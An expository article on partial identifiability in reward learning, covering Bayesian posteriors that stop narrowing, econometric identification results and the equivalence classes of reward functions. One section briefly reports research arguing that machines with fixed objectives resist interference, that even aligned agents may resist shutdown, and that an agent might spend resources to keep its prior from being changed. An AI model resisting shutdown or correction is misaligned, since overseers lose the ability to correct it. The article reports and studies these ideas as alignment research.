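# Partial identifiability of reward functions: how far data can narrow them, and whether the remaining uncertainty makes an agent defer

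## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Reward learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do or say they prefer. What they want is represented as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step of a process, and a machine can then try to make the total as large as possible. Often several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, and no amount of further evidence of the same kind can distinguish some of them. The reward function is then *partially identifiable*.

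Economists worked on closely related problems before AI researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with a log of coupon redemptions, a health economist who studies how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert drivers. They can all see what people did and in what circumstances, but not how much each outcome was worth to the person choosing.

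AI researchers try to infer reward functions from behaviour because people are bad at writing them by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but nobody knows exactly which function. A rough approximation can lead to behaviour that scores well without producing the scrambled egg its owner wanted.

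### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* is a situation the person can be in. For example, Vera starts her commute each morning in the state "at home". An *action* is something the person can do in a state, and Vera can take the bus or ride her bicycle. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. The bicycle always gets Vera to the office on time, while the bus does so on eight mornings out of ten. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state.

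| Action at home | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Office, on time | 0.8 | 10 |
| Bus | Office, late | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bicycle | Office, on time | 1 | 7 |

In the evening she goes home, for a reward of zero, and the next morning she chooses again. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The *return* of a whole sequence of steps is the discounted sum

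$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. A *policy* is a rule for what to do, or with what probability, in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

For Vera, the bus is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average and the bicycle is worth 7. Her choice today doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so the bus is better by 1 and the optimal policy is to take it every day. The rewards in the table depend on the state, the action and the next state, as in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). Many other authors leave out the next state, and this choice affects how far data can narrow down the reward function.

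### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. Stuart Russell introduced IRL under that name in 1998, though control theorists had been studying essentially the same problem since the 1960s (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The data are *demonstrations*, which are records of which action a person took in which state.

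To get from actions back to rewards, the observer has to assume something about how rewards produce actions. The simplest assumption is that people always act optimally. Under it, one morning on the bicycle would prove that the table above is wrong about Vera. That is too strict for most purposes, and the standard alternative is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. The probability of choosing $a$ is then

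$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The sum runs over all the available actions, and the coefficient β measures how rational the person is. With β = 1, Vera takes the bus on 73% of mornings. With β = 5 she takes it on more than 99%, and as β approaches zero the share approaches half. These percentages depend only on the difference in value between the two options, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

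Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by some fixed amount on average. The Boltzmann formula is then the distribution with maximum entropy, meaning roughly the one that adds no further assumptions. This is a reason to use the formula when the observer knows nothing else, but it is weaker as evidence that people behave that way.

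The second source of data is *pairwise comparisons*. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. For stretches $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ with returns $G(\zeta_1)$ and $G(\zeta_2)$, the Boltzmann formula becomes

$$P(\zeta_1 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_1))}{\exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_1)) + \exp(\beta\, G(\zeta_2))}.$$

If someone asks Vera to compare a punctual bus trip (10) with a bicycle trip (7), she picks the bus trip about 95% of the time at β = 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It is closely related to the Elo rating in chess, in which the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

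Comparisons are useful where nobody can demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game, and the contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. A neural network fitted a reward function to the answers while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy to maximise it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, for which the researchers had no obvious way to write a reward by hand. The formula implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward between two clips grows, but human raters keep making some mistakes on easy pairs, so the researchers added a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random.

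The two formulas look alike because both describe a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two options shown on the screen. In a demonstration, it includes everything the person could have done instead, which the observer has to guess and may get wrong. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. Suppose a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one around the rug to the one across it. This rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration of the same path gives some, because the person could also have taken paths that miss the goal. Jeon and colleagues treat even switching a robot off as a choice from a set, since the person could have done nothing but preferred stopping the robot to letting it continue.

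### Two kinds of uncertainty

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward function before any data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed choices if a given candidate were true, and for demonstrations it is the Boltzmann formula multiplied over all the recorded choices. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing the data:

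$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\, p(R)}{p(D)}.$$

Suppose an observer knows that β = 1 and is deciding between the reward function in the table and a rival in which the bicycle is worth 9 instead of 7. Under the rival, the bicycle is better than the bus by 1, so the rival predicts the bus on only 27% of mornings. Each bus morning multiplies the odds in favour of the table by about 2.7, and each bicycle morning divides them by the same factor. If the odds start equal, then after seven bus mornings and three bicycle mornings they are roughly 55 to 1 in favour of the table. The remaining doubt is due to the small number of observations, and a long enough record would make it arbitrarily small.

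Under another rival reward function, Vera does not mind being late. A bus trip is worth 8 whether or not it is punctual, and the bicycle is still worth 7. The bus is again worth 8 on average, so the formula again predicts that she takes it on 73% of mornings. Every possible record of Vera's commuting is exactly as probable under this reward function as under the one in the table, so ten years of observation would not help tell the two apart. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish this kind of doubt, which would persist even with unlimited demonstrations, from the doubt that comes from having a limited set.

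The second sort is what statisticians and economists call a failure of identification. In the classic case, from 1915, the economist Philip Wright noticed that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, frames the general question as what one could learn from unlimited data of the type one has. An unknown quantity is *identifiable* if different values always imply different distributions of the data. Two values are *observationally equivalent* if the data could have the same distribution under both. The question of identification comes before any choice of estimation method, because no method can distinguish observationally equivalent values.

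Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would have after unlimited observation. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same *equivalence class* when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. The reward function is identifiable from that source if every class has a single member. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would determine its class but that class has more than one member.

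An equivalence class therefore depends on the source of the data. Vera's two reward functions, the one that penalises lateness and the one that ignores it, are in the same class for demonstrations of her commute, but comparisons can separate them. If she is asked to choose between a punctual bus trip and a late one, the first reward function predicts that she will almost always pick the punctual trip, while the second predicts that she is equally likely to pick either. A class also depends on the assumed link between reward and choice, so an observer who is wrong about how Vera decides may be using the wrong classes.

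Russell's 1998 paper observed that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed rules of thumb for picking one of the many reward functions that fit. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still present it as a basic feature of the subject. It took until 2023 for Skalse and colleagues to work out exactly which reward functions cannot be distinguished using each of a wide range of data sources, including trajectory comparisons.

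### Why it matters whether the uncertainty lasts

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If an assistant only has to book Vera's usual trip tomorrow, it doesn't need to know which of the two reward functions that fit her commuting is right, because both recommend the bus. If the bus starts arriving on time only half the time, however, the two functions recommend different choices. The value of the bus drops to 5, which is worse than cycling, if Vera minds being late, and stays at 8 if she does not.

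Russell's work made it a safety question whether an AI system should *remain* unsure about what people want. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a fixed objective will defend itself against interference. Russell proposes instead that the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. The hope is that such a machine will accept correction, because a person's objection is evidence that it has misjudged what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this hope in a model where an uncertain robot prefers to leave its off switch working, provided the human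 is not too irrational. But *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later generalisation in which private information can lead even well-aligned agents to resist shutdown.

However, both Russell and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent can learn nothing more about the reward, its uncertainty makes no difference to its behaviour. It can average the candidate reward functions and act as though the average were certain. An assistant that gives equal probability to Vera's two reward functions would act as if it were certain that a punctual bus trip was worth 9 and a late one 4. The unreliable bus would then be worth 6.5 on average and the bicycle 7, so the assistant would choose the bicycle. This argument fails only if the assistant may still get more evidence, for instance by asking.

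Partial identifiability means that some uncertainty about the reward function remains however much data of a given kind an agent has. Someone who wants a machine to stay cautious permanently would hope for this. But when data cannot remove the uncertainty, the agent can average over the reward functions that remain possible and act on the result. Does the remaining uncertainty give the agent a lasting reason to let people correct it or switch it off, or does it have no effect on what the agent does?

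## Why the posterior stops narrowing

The reason lies in Bayes' theorem. For two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$, divide the posterior probability of the first by that of the second. The term $p(D)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{p(R_1 \mid D)}{p(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid R_1)}{p(D \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{p(R_1)}{p(R_2)}.$$

The data affect the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio, the first factor on the right. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same equivalence class, every possible record is equally probable under both, so the ratio is exactly 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however many observations there are.

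Data can still shift probability from one class to another. If $c$ is the class that contains $R$, then

$$p(R \mid D) = p(c \mid D)\, p(R \mid c).$$

The first factor changes with the observations and normally approaches 1 for the true class as they accumulate. The second factor, the share of the class's prior probability that belongs to $R$, never changes. The uncertainty it leaves in the posterior, however much data of the same kind arrives, is the *floor*.

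### Three reward functions for Vera

Suppose an observer starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to A, the reward function in Vera's table; 0.2 to B, the rival under which she does not mind being late; and 0.3 to C, the rival under which the bicycle is worth 9. With β = 1 as before, A and B both predict that she takes the bus on 73% of mornings, and C predicts 27%, so A and B form one class and C forms another.

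*Entropy* measures the observer's uncertainty in bits:

$$H(R) = -\sum_R p(R) \log_2 p(R).$$

It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for certainty. Here it starts at about 1.49 bits and then falls as follows.

| Record of Vera's commute | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 1.49 |
| 1 morning, by bus | 0.617 | 0.247 | 0.136 | 1.32 |
| 10 mornings, 7 by bus | 0.709 | 0.283 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
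| 100 mornings, 73 by bus | 0.714 | 0.286 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.86 |

A is two and a half times as probable as B in every row. As the record rules out C, the probabilities of A and B approach 5/7 and 2/7, and the entropy levels off at 0.86 bits. B's probability rises from 20% to 29%, although no morning's evidence has favoured it over A, because A and B split the probability lost by C in the same 5:2 ratio.

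The same limit has a general form for any finite list of reward functions. Write $H(R \mid D)$ for the entropy that remains, on average, after seeing the data. The *mutual information* $I(R;D) = H(R) - H(R \mid D)$ is the average amount that the data remove. Since the data depend on $R$ only through its class $f(R)$, they cannot carry more information about $R$ than the class itself does:

$$I(R;D) \le H(f(R)).$$

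A reward function determines its class, so $H(R) = H(f(R)) + H(R \mid f(R))$. Putting the two together gives

$$H(R \mid D) \ge H(R) - H(f(R)) = H(R \mid f(R)).$$

The class has an entropy of 0.88 bits, which is the most an observer can learn on average from watching Vera's commute. The average floor is therefore about 0.60 bits. This is lower than the 0.86 in the table because the average includes the cases where C is true and the observer ends up certain.

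Data can even leave an observer less certain than before. If the priors were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the entropy would start at 0.57 bits, and a record that ruled out C would raise it to 1 bit. The observer would go from being nearly sure of C to finding the other two candidates equally likely.

A different kind of data can narrow the posterior further. If Vera is asked once and picks a punctual bus trip over a late one, the odds of A against B double from 2.5 to 5, because that answer is twice as likely under A as under B, which gives it a probability of one half. A hundred mornings of data could not shift the odds that far. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) describes the general pattern. In the limit, combining sources of data leaves only the values that every source allows. More data from one source doesn't narrow this set, because that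 source still allows the same values.

### What statisticians have proved

Statisticians and economists studied this kind of posterior long before anyone applied it to reward functions. They call the set of values that unlimited data could not rule out the *identified set* or *identification region*. For a reward function, this set is the equivalence class.

Poirier (1998) pointed out in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that a Bayesian can always analyse a nonidentified model if the prior is *proper*, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. For some quantities, however, the posterior will be identical to the prior. Without a proper prior, the posterior may not be a probability distribution. For example, adding the same constant to the value of every option leaves Vera's predicted choices unchanged, so an observer who starts with a flat prior over every constant from minus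 infinity to infinity will still have that prior after any number of mornings.

Poirier and later Paul Gustafson split the unknowns into λ, which fixes the distribution of the data, and θ, which has no further effect on that distribution once λ is given. With more data, the posterior for λ narrows around the truth, but the distribution of θ given λ stays at its prior, $p(\theta \mid \lambda)$. According to Jiang, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) showed this rigorously in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. Jiang extended the result to models in which no such clean split exists and the observer assumes only some inequalities between averages. The limiting posterior gives no probability to values outside the identified region. Inside the region, its shape depends on the prior. If the prior on the nuisance parameter is suitably flat, the limiting posterior is the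 prior on the parameter of interest, cut off at the region's edges.

In Moon and Schorfheide's simplest example, a parameter θ lies between φ and φ + 1. The observer sees measurements that scatter around φ with a variance of 1 and contain no other information about θ. Rounding down can produce such a gap. If a register drops the fraction from every measurement, the true average is between 0 and 1 above the recorded average, and recording more measurements doesn't narrow that range.

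Suppose the observer has no prior opinion about φ and considers every value of θ between φ and φ + 1 equally probable. After $n$ measurements, the posterior variance of θ is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{12}.$$

The first term comes from the limited sample and the second from the gap. The standard deviation falls from 1.04 after one measurement to 0.31 after a hundred, but no number of measurements can bring it below 0.289. Suppose a second observer suspects that the dropped fractions are usually large, and so has a prior density proportional to θ − φ. As data accumulate, this observer's estimate of θ settles at φ + 2/3 and the first observer's at φ + 1/2, so the estimates would still differ by 1/6 even if the observers shared all their data.

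*Bayesian Analysis in Moment Inequality Models* (Liao and Jiang, 2010) shows that, as the sample grows, the posterior density falls towards zero exponentially fast outside the identified region but stays above a positive constant inside it. One of the paper's examples is missing data. If a fifth of the people in a survey don't answer a yes-or-no question and half of the whole sample say yes, the true share of yes could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Surveying ten times as many people doesn't narrow that range if a fifth of them still don't answer.

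### Confidence that more data cannot correct

A Bayesian often reports a *credible interval*, a range that contains the unknown with a posterior probability of, say, 95%. In ordinary problems it shrinks towards the true value. In the rounding example, the first observer's interval stops shrinking as it approaches the range from φ + 0.025 to φ + 0.975. If the true average is φ + 0.99, the interval will miss it in the limit, and more data will make a miss more likely.

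*On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) showed that this all-or-nothing behaviour is general. As data accumulate, the chance that the interval contains a given truth approaches either 0% or 100%. The 95% label still holds in the sense that, if the truth were drawn at random from the observer's own prior, the interval would contain it 95% of the time. This gives little reassurance to an observer who faces one particular truth and cannot check the prior.

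It also doesn't help if the prior was accurate about the things the observer can check. Gustafson proved that the failures make up the same 5% of the prior's probability whatever values the observable quantities take. Correctly guessing how often Vera takes the bus gives an observer no more reason to trust their guess about whether she minds being late.

Other statisticians would report the identified set itself. Moon and Schorfheide compared the two approaches and found that in large samples the shortest Bayesian credible sets leave out parts of the estimated identified set. Frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges, because they allow for sampling error in where those edges lie and do not use a prior to favour some values inside.

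Data can determine the identified set, but not which point in it is the true parameter. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, found that the prior's influence on the posterior for the identified set disappears as the data grow, while its influence on the posterior for the parameter persists. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, extended this kind of result to a wide range of models of people's choices. They put the prior on the probability of each choice in each circumstance, which the data reveal, and compute the identified set from those probabilities. Under conditions that include a correct model, they proved that the posterior for the set is *consistent*, meaning that it concentrates on the true set as the data grow.

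Tamer and Walker also simulated people repeatedly choosing between two options, where each choice could depend on the one before. The posterior concentrated more closely around the true set as the sample grew from 100 to 2,000 people, with 200 simulated datasets at each sample size. Similarly, with enough demonstrations, a reward learner can become practically certain which class contains the true reward, and therefore which questions it can never answer with further demonstrations.

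This relies on the model being right. If no parameter value fits the true choice probabilities, Tamer and Walker's method can detect this, because the posterior probability that the identified set is empty approaches 1. Someone may still want the values that come closest to fitting, but when several come equally close, the posterior can concentrate on only some of them and look more precise than it should. Tamer and Walker suggest reporting a slightly enlarged set in that case.

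Leaving out a candidate reward function is a different mistake, and it can't be detected from the data. Suppose the designer of Vera's assistant never lists B as a candidate because they assume everyone minds being late. As the mornings rule out C, the probability of A climbs to 1 and the entropy falls to zero. The assistant becomes certain that Vera minds being late, even though it has watched the same commute as the observer who stopped at 5/7. No test of how well the model fits can reveal the omission, because A fits perfectly and B would have fitted just as well. A fixed assumption about how rational Vera is can create false certainty in the same way. It is therefore worth checking which candidates the designers left out when a reward learner reports that it is confident.

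### Is the shape inside the class worth anything?

Within a class, the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of complete reward functions. But two classes can lead to different posteriors over a single feature of the reward function, such as the penalty for being late, even if they allow the same range of values for it.

Gustafson's *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011) illustrates this with a medical trial in which some patients always take the treatment, some never take it, and the rest follow their assignment. Nobody sees how those who always take the treatment would do without it, or how those who never take it would do with it, so the data give only a range for the average effect. In two hypothetical trials, 60% of patients comply and the range is 0.3 to 0.7. In the first, 5% always take the treatment and 35% never do, while in the second the figures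 are 15% and 25%. The posterior is more peaked in the second trial because the two groups' unseen average outcomes have more equal weight there, so extreme values of one are more likely to offset those of the other.

So the data affect the posterior's shape, but only through the prior, which treats the two unseen averages as independent and equally likely to take any value. The gain is also small. Gustafson compared the full posterior with the best one available to someone who learns only the range. The full posterior's density at the true value was typically 2.4% higher in the trial example and about 0.3% higher in an example from genetics.

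Making good use of the prior inside the range made more difference. In the trial example, the best posterior given only the range typically had about 15% higher density at the true value than the original prior truncated to the range. However, Gustafson scored all these methods on true values drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian method uses, and acknowledges that the prior naturally does well on that test. Gustafson has still suggested, as have Liao and Jiang, that being able to weigh values inside the region is a strength of the Bayesian approach. Gustafson notes that Moon and Schorfheide are more cautious.

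Both sides have a point. If the prior contains real knowledge, such as a survey showing that most commuters hate being late, discarding it would waste evidence. But that evidence comes from outside the data at hand and has to be justified separately. If the prior is only a convenient default, so is the 5/7 for A, however many mornings of data we have.

One way to keep the two apart is to use many priors at once. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, notes that ordinary Bayesian conclusions can be highly sensitive to the prior in these models, and studies *robust* Bayesian methods, which replace the single prior with a set. In a common version, the priors all agree on the probability of each class but may divide it among the class's members in any way. For Vera, every prior would give 0.7 to the class of A and B and 0.3 to C. Once the record has ruled out C, the probability of A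 can be anything from 0 to 1, which shows that the observer has learned nothing about whether A or B is correct.

### Angels and preferences

Scientists seldom worry about indistinguishable theories, and Stuart Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* asks why preferences should be any different. Armstrong invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could favour one theory over the other, so their relative odds stay where the prior set them. Most people would give the angels very low odds because of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are more probable. But the odds hardly matter, because an engineer who believed in the angels would calculate the same satellite orbits as everyone else.

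Two accounts of a person's preferences can be indistinguishable in the same way. If they predict the same behaviour, observing more of it will not change the odds between them. A physicist uses a theory to make predictions, and the two theories make the same ones. But the designer of an AI system may want it to *maximise* the preferences it has inferred, and two accounts that predict the same behaviour can differ on what would be good for the person. One commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. Perhaps they want the coffee, or perhaps they would rather drink less but cannot wake up without it. With a suitable account of the person's mistakes, both explanations predict the same behaviour. A machine acting on the first would make more coffee, and one acting on the second would help the person cut down.

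Armstrong adds that Occam's razor is less help here than in physics. The simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational, so even their apparent mistakes are intended. Armstrong considers this known to be false. A prior that favours simplicity would therefore favour the wrong member of the class, and no amount of observed behaviour would correct the error.

Another comment on the post weakens the contrast with physics. An agent that cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on whether it believed in them, and its belief could come only from its prior. It would even give up resources to stop anyone from changing that prior, although the change would not alter any prediction. The choice between the two theories of gravity makes no practical difference because almost nobody cares about the angels. With preferences, the data may leave open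 exactly what the machine is supposed to promote.

Vera's case is milder than the coffee drinker's because her two reward functions, A and B, predict the same choices only while the bus stays as reliable as it is now. With the unreliable bus, A would predict that she takes it on only 12% of mornings, while B would still predict 73%, so a few weeks of watching would probably separate them. But an assistant that had to book her trip on the first of those mornings would still have only its prior odds between A and B to rely on.

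## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Vera's reward functions A and B give an average bus trip the same value but divide it differently between punctual and late arrivals. Skalse and colleagues worked out every change to a reward function that leaves a person's behaviour unchanged, for three models of how people choose. In these models, people either always act optimally, are Boltzmann-rational, or are *entropy-maximising*, which is like being Boltzmann-rational except that people allow for the noise in their own future choices. For each model, two reward functions are in the same equivalence class if and only if one of these changes turns the first into the second.

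### Moving reward between outcomes

The change that turns A into B is *successor redistribution*. It moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected value, so that for every state $s$ and action $a$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}[R_1(s,a,S')],$$

where $S'$ is the random next state. A and B both give a bus trip 8 on average. So does a reward function that gives 5 for a punctual trip and 20 for a late one, which means that an observer cannot even rule out that Vera likes being late. Rewards for steps that cannot happen are completely free. The bicycle is never late, so the reward for a late bicycle trip could be a million or minus a million without affecting her choices.

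A better model of how Vera decides wouldn't remove the ambiguity, as long as her choices depend only on the expected return of each option. Skalse and colleagues proved that even the exact values $Q^*(s,a)$ would determine the reward function only up to successor redistribution. Anything computed from those values, including her choice probabilities, leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous.

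Many authors remove this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. A and B then become the same function, which gives 8 for the bus and 7 for the bicycle. Cao and colleagues note that this loses no generality as long as the transition probabilities stay fixed, but the shared function doesn't show whether Vera minds being late.

### Moving reward through time

*Potential shaping* moves reward from one time step to another. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and let

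$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the problem has final states, their potential must be zero. Along any path, the potential of each state after the first comes in twice, once with a plus sign when the person enters the state and once with a minus sign when they take the next step. The discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

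Every path from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of paths doesn't change.

In a world with two states, 1 and 2, a person can stay put or move to the other state at each step. The discount factor is 0.9, and each step that ends in state 2 earns a reward of 1. We assign a potential of 10 to state 2 and 0 to state 1. The table shows the return from taking each step and acting optimally afterwards.

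| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | 9 | −1 |

One reward function seems to describe a person who enjoys every moment in state 2, and the other a person who gets a single large reward for arriving, gets nothing for staying and hates to leave. Both people go to state 2 and stay there. If the second person left in order to arrive again, they would lose 10 now and gain 0.9 × 10 = 9, a net loss of 1. In both states and under both reward functions, the better step is worth exactly 1 more than the other, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time.

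Potential shaping began as a tool for designers, who often help a machine learn faster by giving it small extra rewards for making progress. These rewards can change which policy is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to extra rewards that do not come from a potential, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 9 for moving from state 1 to state 2 but forgets the matching penalty for leaving. Going back and forth then earns 10 on every second step. Starting from state 1, this is worth about 53, compared with 19 for going to state 2 and staying.

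The same paper also proved a converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when nothing is known about the environment. Designers could use potential shaping to add rewards safely, but it also means that someone trying to infer a reward function cannot detect some differences between reward functions from optimal behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor.

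### What noisy choices reveal

Entropy-maximising people expect to go on choosing noisily, and they get a bonus for varied behaviour on top of their reward. Their choice probabilities have the same exponential form as those of Boltzmann-rational people, but with $Q^*$ replaced by the "soft" value

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(S',a'))\right].$$

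Skalse and colleagues proved that both kinds of behaviour determine the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution, provided that the observer knows β. To see why, take the logarithm of the choice probabilities for two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state and subtract:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = \beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)].$$

An observer learns how much better one action is than another in each state, but not how good the state is overall. That leaves one unknown number per state, and together these numbers form a potential function.

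Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function of state and action has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the observer sees only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. In the two-state world, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

They also give a formula for every member of the class when the person is entropy-maximising. Choose any function $v$ that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then fits the behaviour and has $v$ as its value function:

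$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(S')].$$

The simplest choice is $v = 0$. With β = 1, the reward then equals the logarithm of the choice probability. In the two-state world, a step to state 2 earns −0.31 and a step to state 1 earns −1.31. This reward describes a demonstrator who never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a demonstrator.

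The class is larger if the observer does not know β. Only the product of β and the values affects the choice probabilities, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves them unchanged. Vera takes the bus on 73% of mornings whether β = 1 and the rewards are 10, 0 and 7, or β = 0.1 and the rewards are 100, 0 and 70. The observer cannot tell whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully, but can still learn ratios, for example that one difference in value is three times another. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting β to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

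### Why perfect behaviour reveals less

If Vera always took the better option, she would take the bus every morning. An observer would learn that the bus is better but not by how much. Occasional mistakes give information about the size of the difference, because a person makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

The class for optimal behaviour consists of *optimality-preserving transformations*. $R_2$ belongs to the class of $R_1$ if there is a function Ψ that gives a number to each state and satisfies

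$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal in $s$ under $R_1$. Here Ψ is the value function for $R_2$. To construct a member of the class, choose any Ψ, give each optimal action the expected reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action anything less. With Ψ = 0, for example, a step to state 2 earns nothing and a step to state 1 earns a negative amount, which could be −1 or −1,000. Potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number are all special cases.

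This class is larger than the one allowed by Ng and colleagues' converse because they required the optimal policy to remain optimal in every possible environment. Here the environment is fixed, so the rewards can be changed in many more ways.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem for optimal behaviour assumes that a person with several equally good options sometimes takes each of them. Without that assumption, a reward function of zero everywhere would also fit, because every policy is optimal under it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* dealt with this harder case for rewards that depend only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

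$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

$R$ lists the reward for arriving in each state, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under the action. The condition means replacing the policy's choice with $a$ for one step doesn't raise the expected return in any state. For a person who always goes to state 2, it reduces to $R(2) \ge R(1)$, and an observer can learn nothing more about the reward from watching this person, however long they watch.

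### States that nobody visits

Demonstrations show what a person does only in the states they reach, not their whole policy. This makes little difference for Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising people, because they take every action with some probability and so, over a long enough record, will reach every state that can be reached from where they start. Skalse and colleagues proved that seeing these people's demonstrations instead of their whole policy adds ambiguity only about the rewards for steps that cannot be reached. If no sequence of Vera's actions leads to the ferry terminal, her rewards there could be anything.

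A person acting optimally may never visit places they could easily reach. Suppose someone starts in state 2 of the two-state world and never leaves. An observer never sees what they would do in state 1, so the theorem allows any set of actions to be optimal there. The rewards in state 1 are still partly constrained. If staying there earned 100 per step, being there would be worth 1,000, and the person would leave state 2 unless moving carried a penalty of more than 890. An observer therefore cannot distinguish someone who has no interest in state 1 from someone who would love it but finds the penalty for moving too large.

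### The same result in economics

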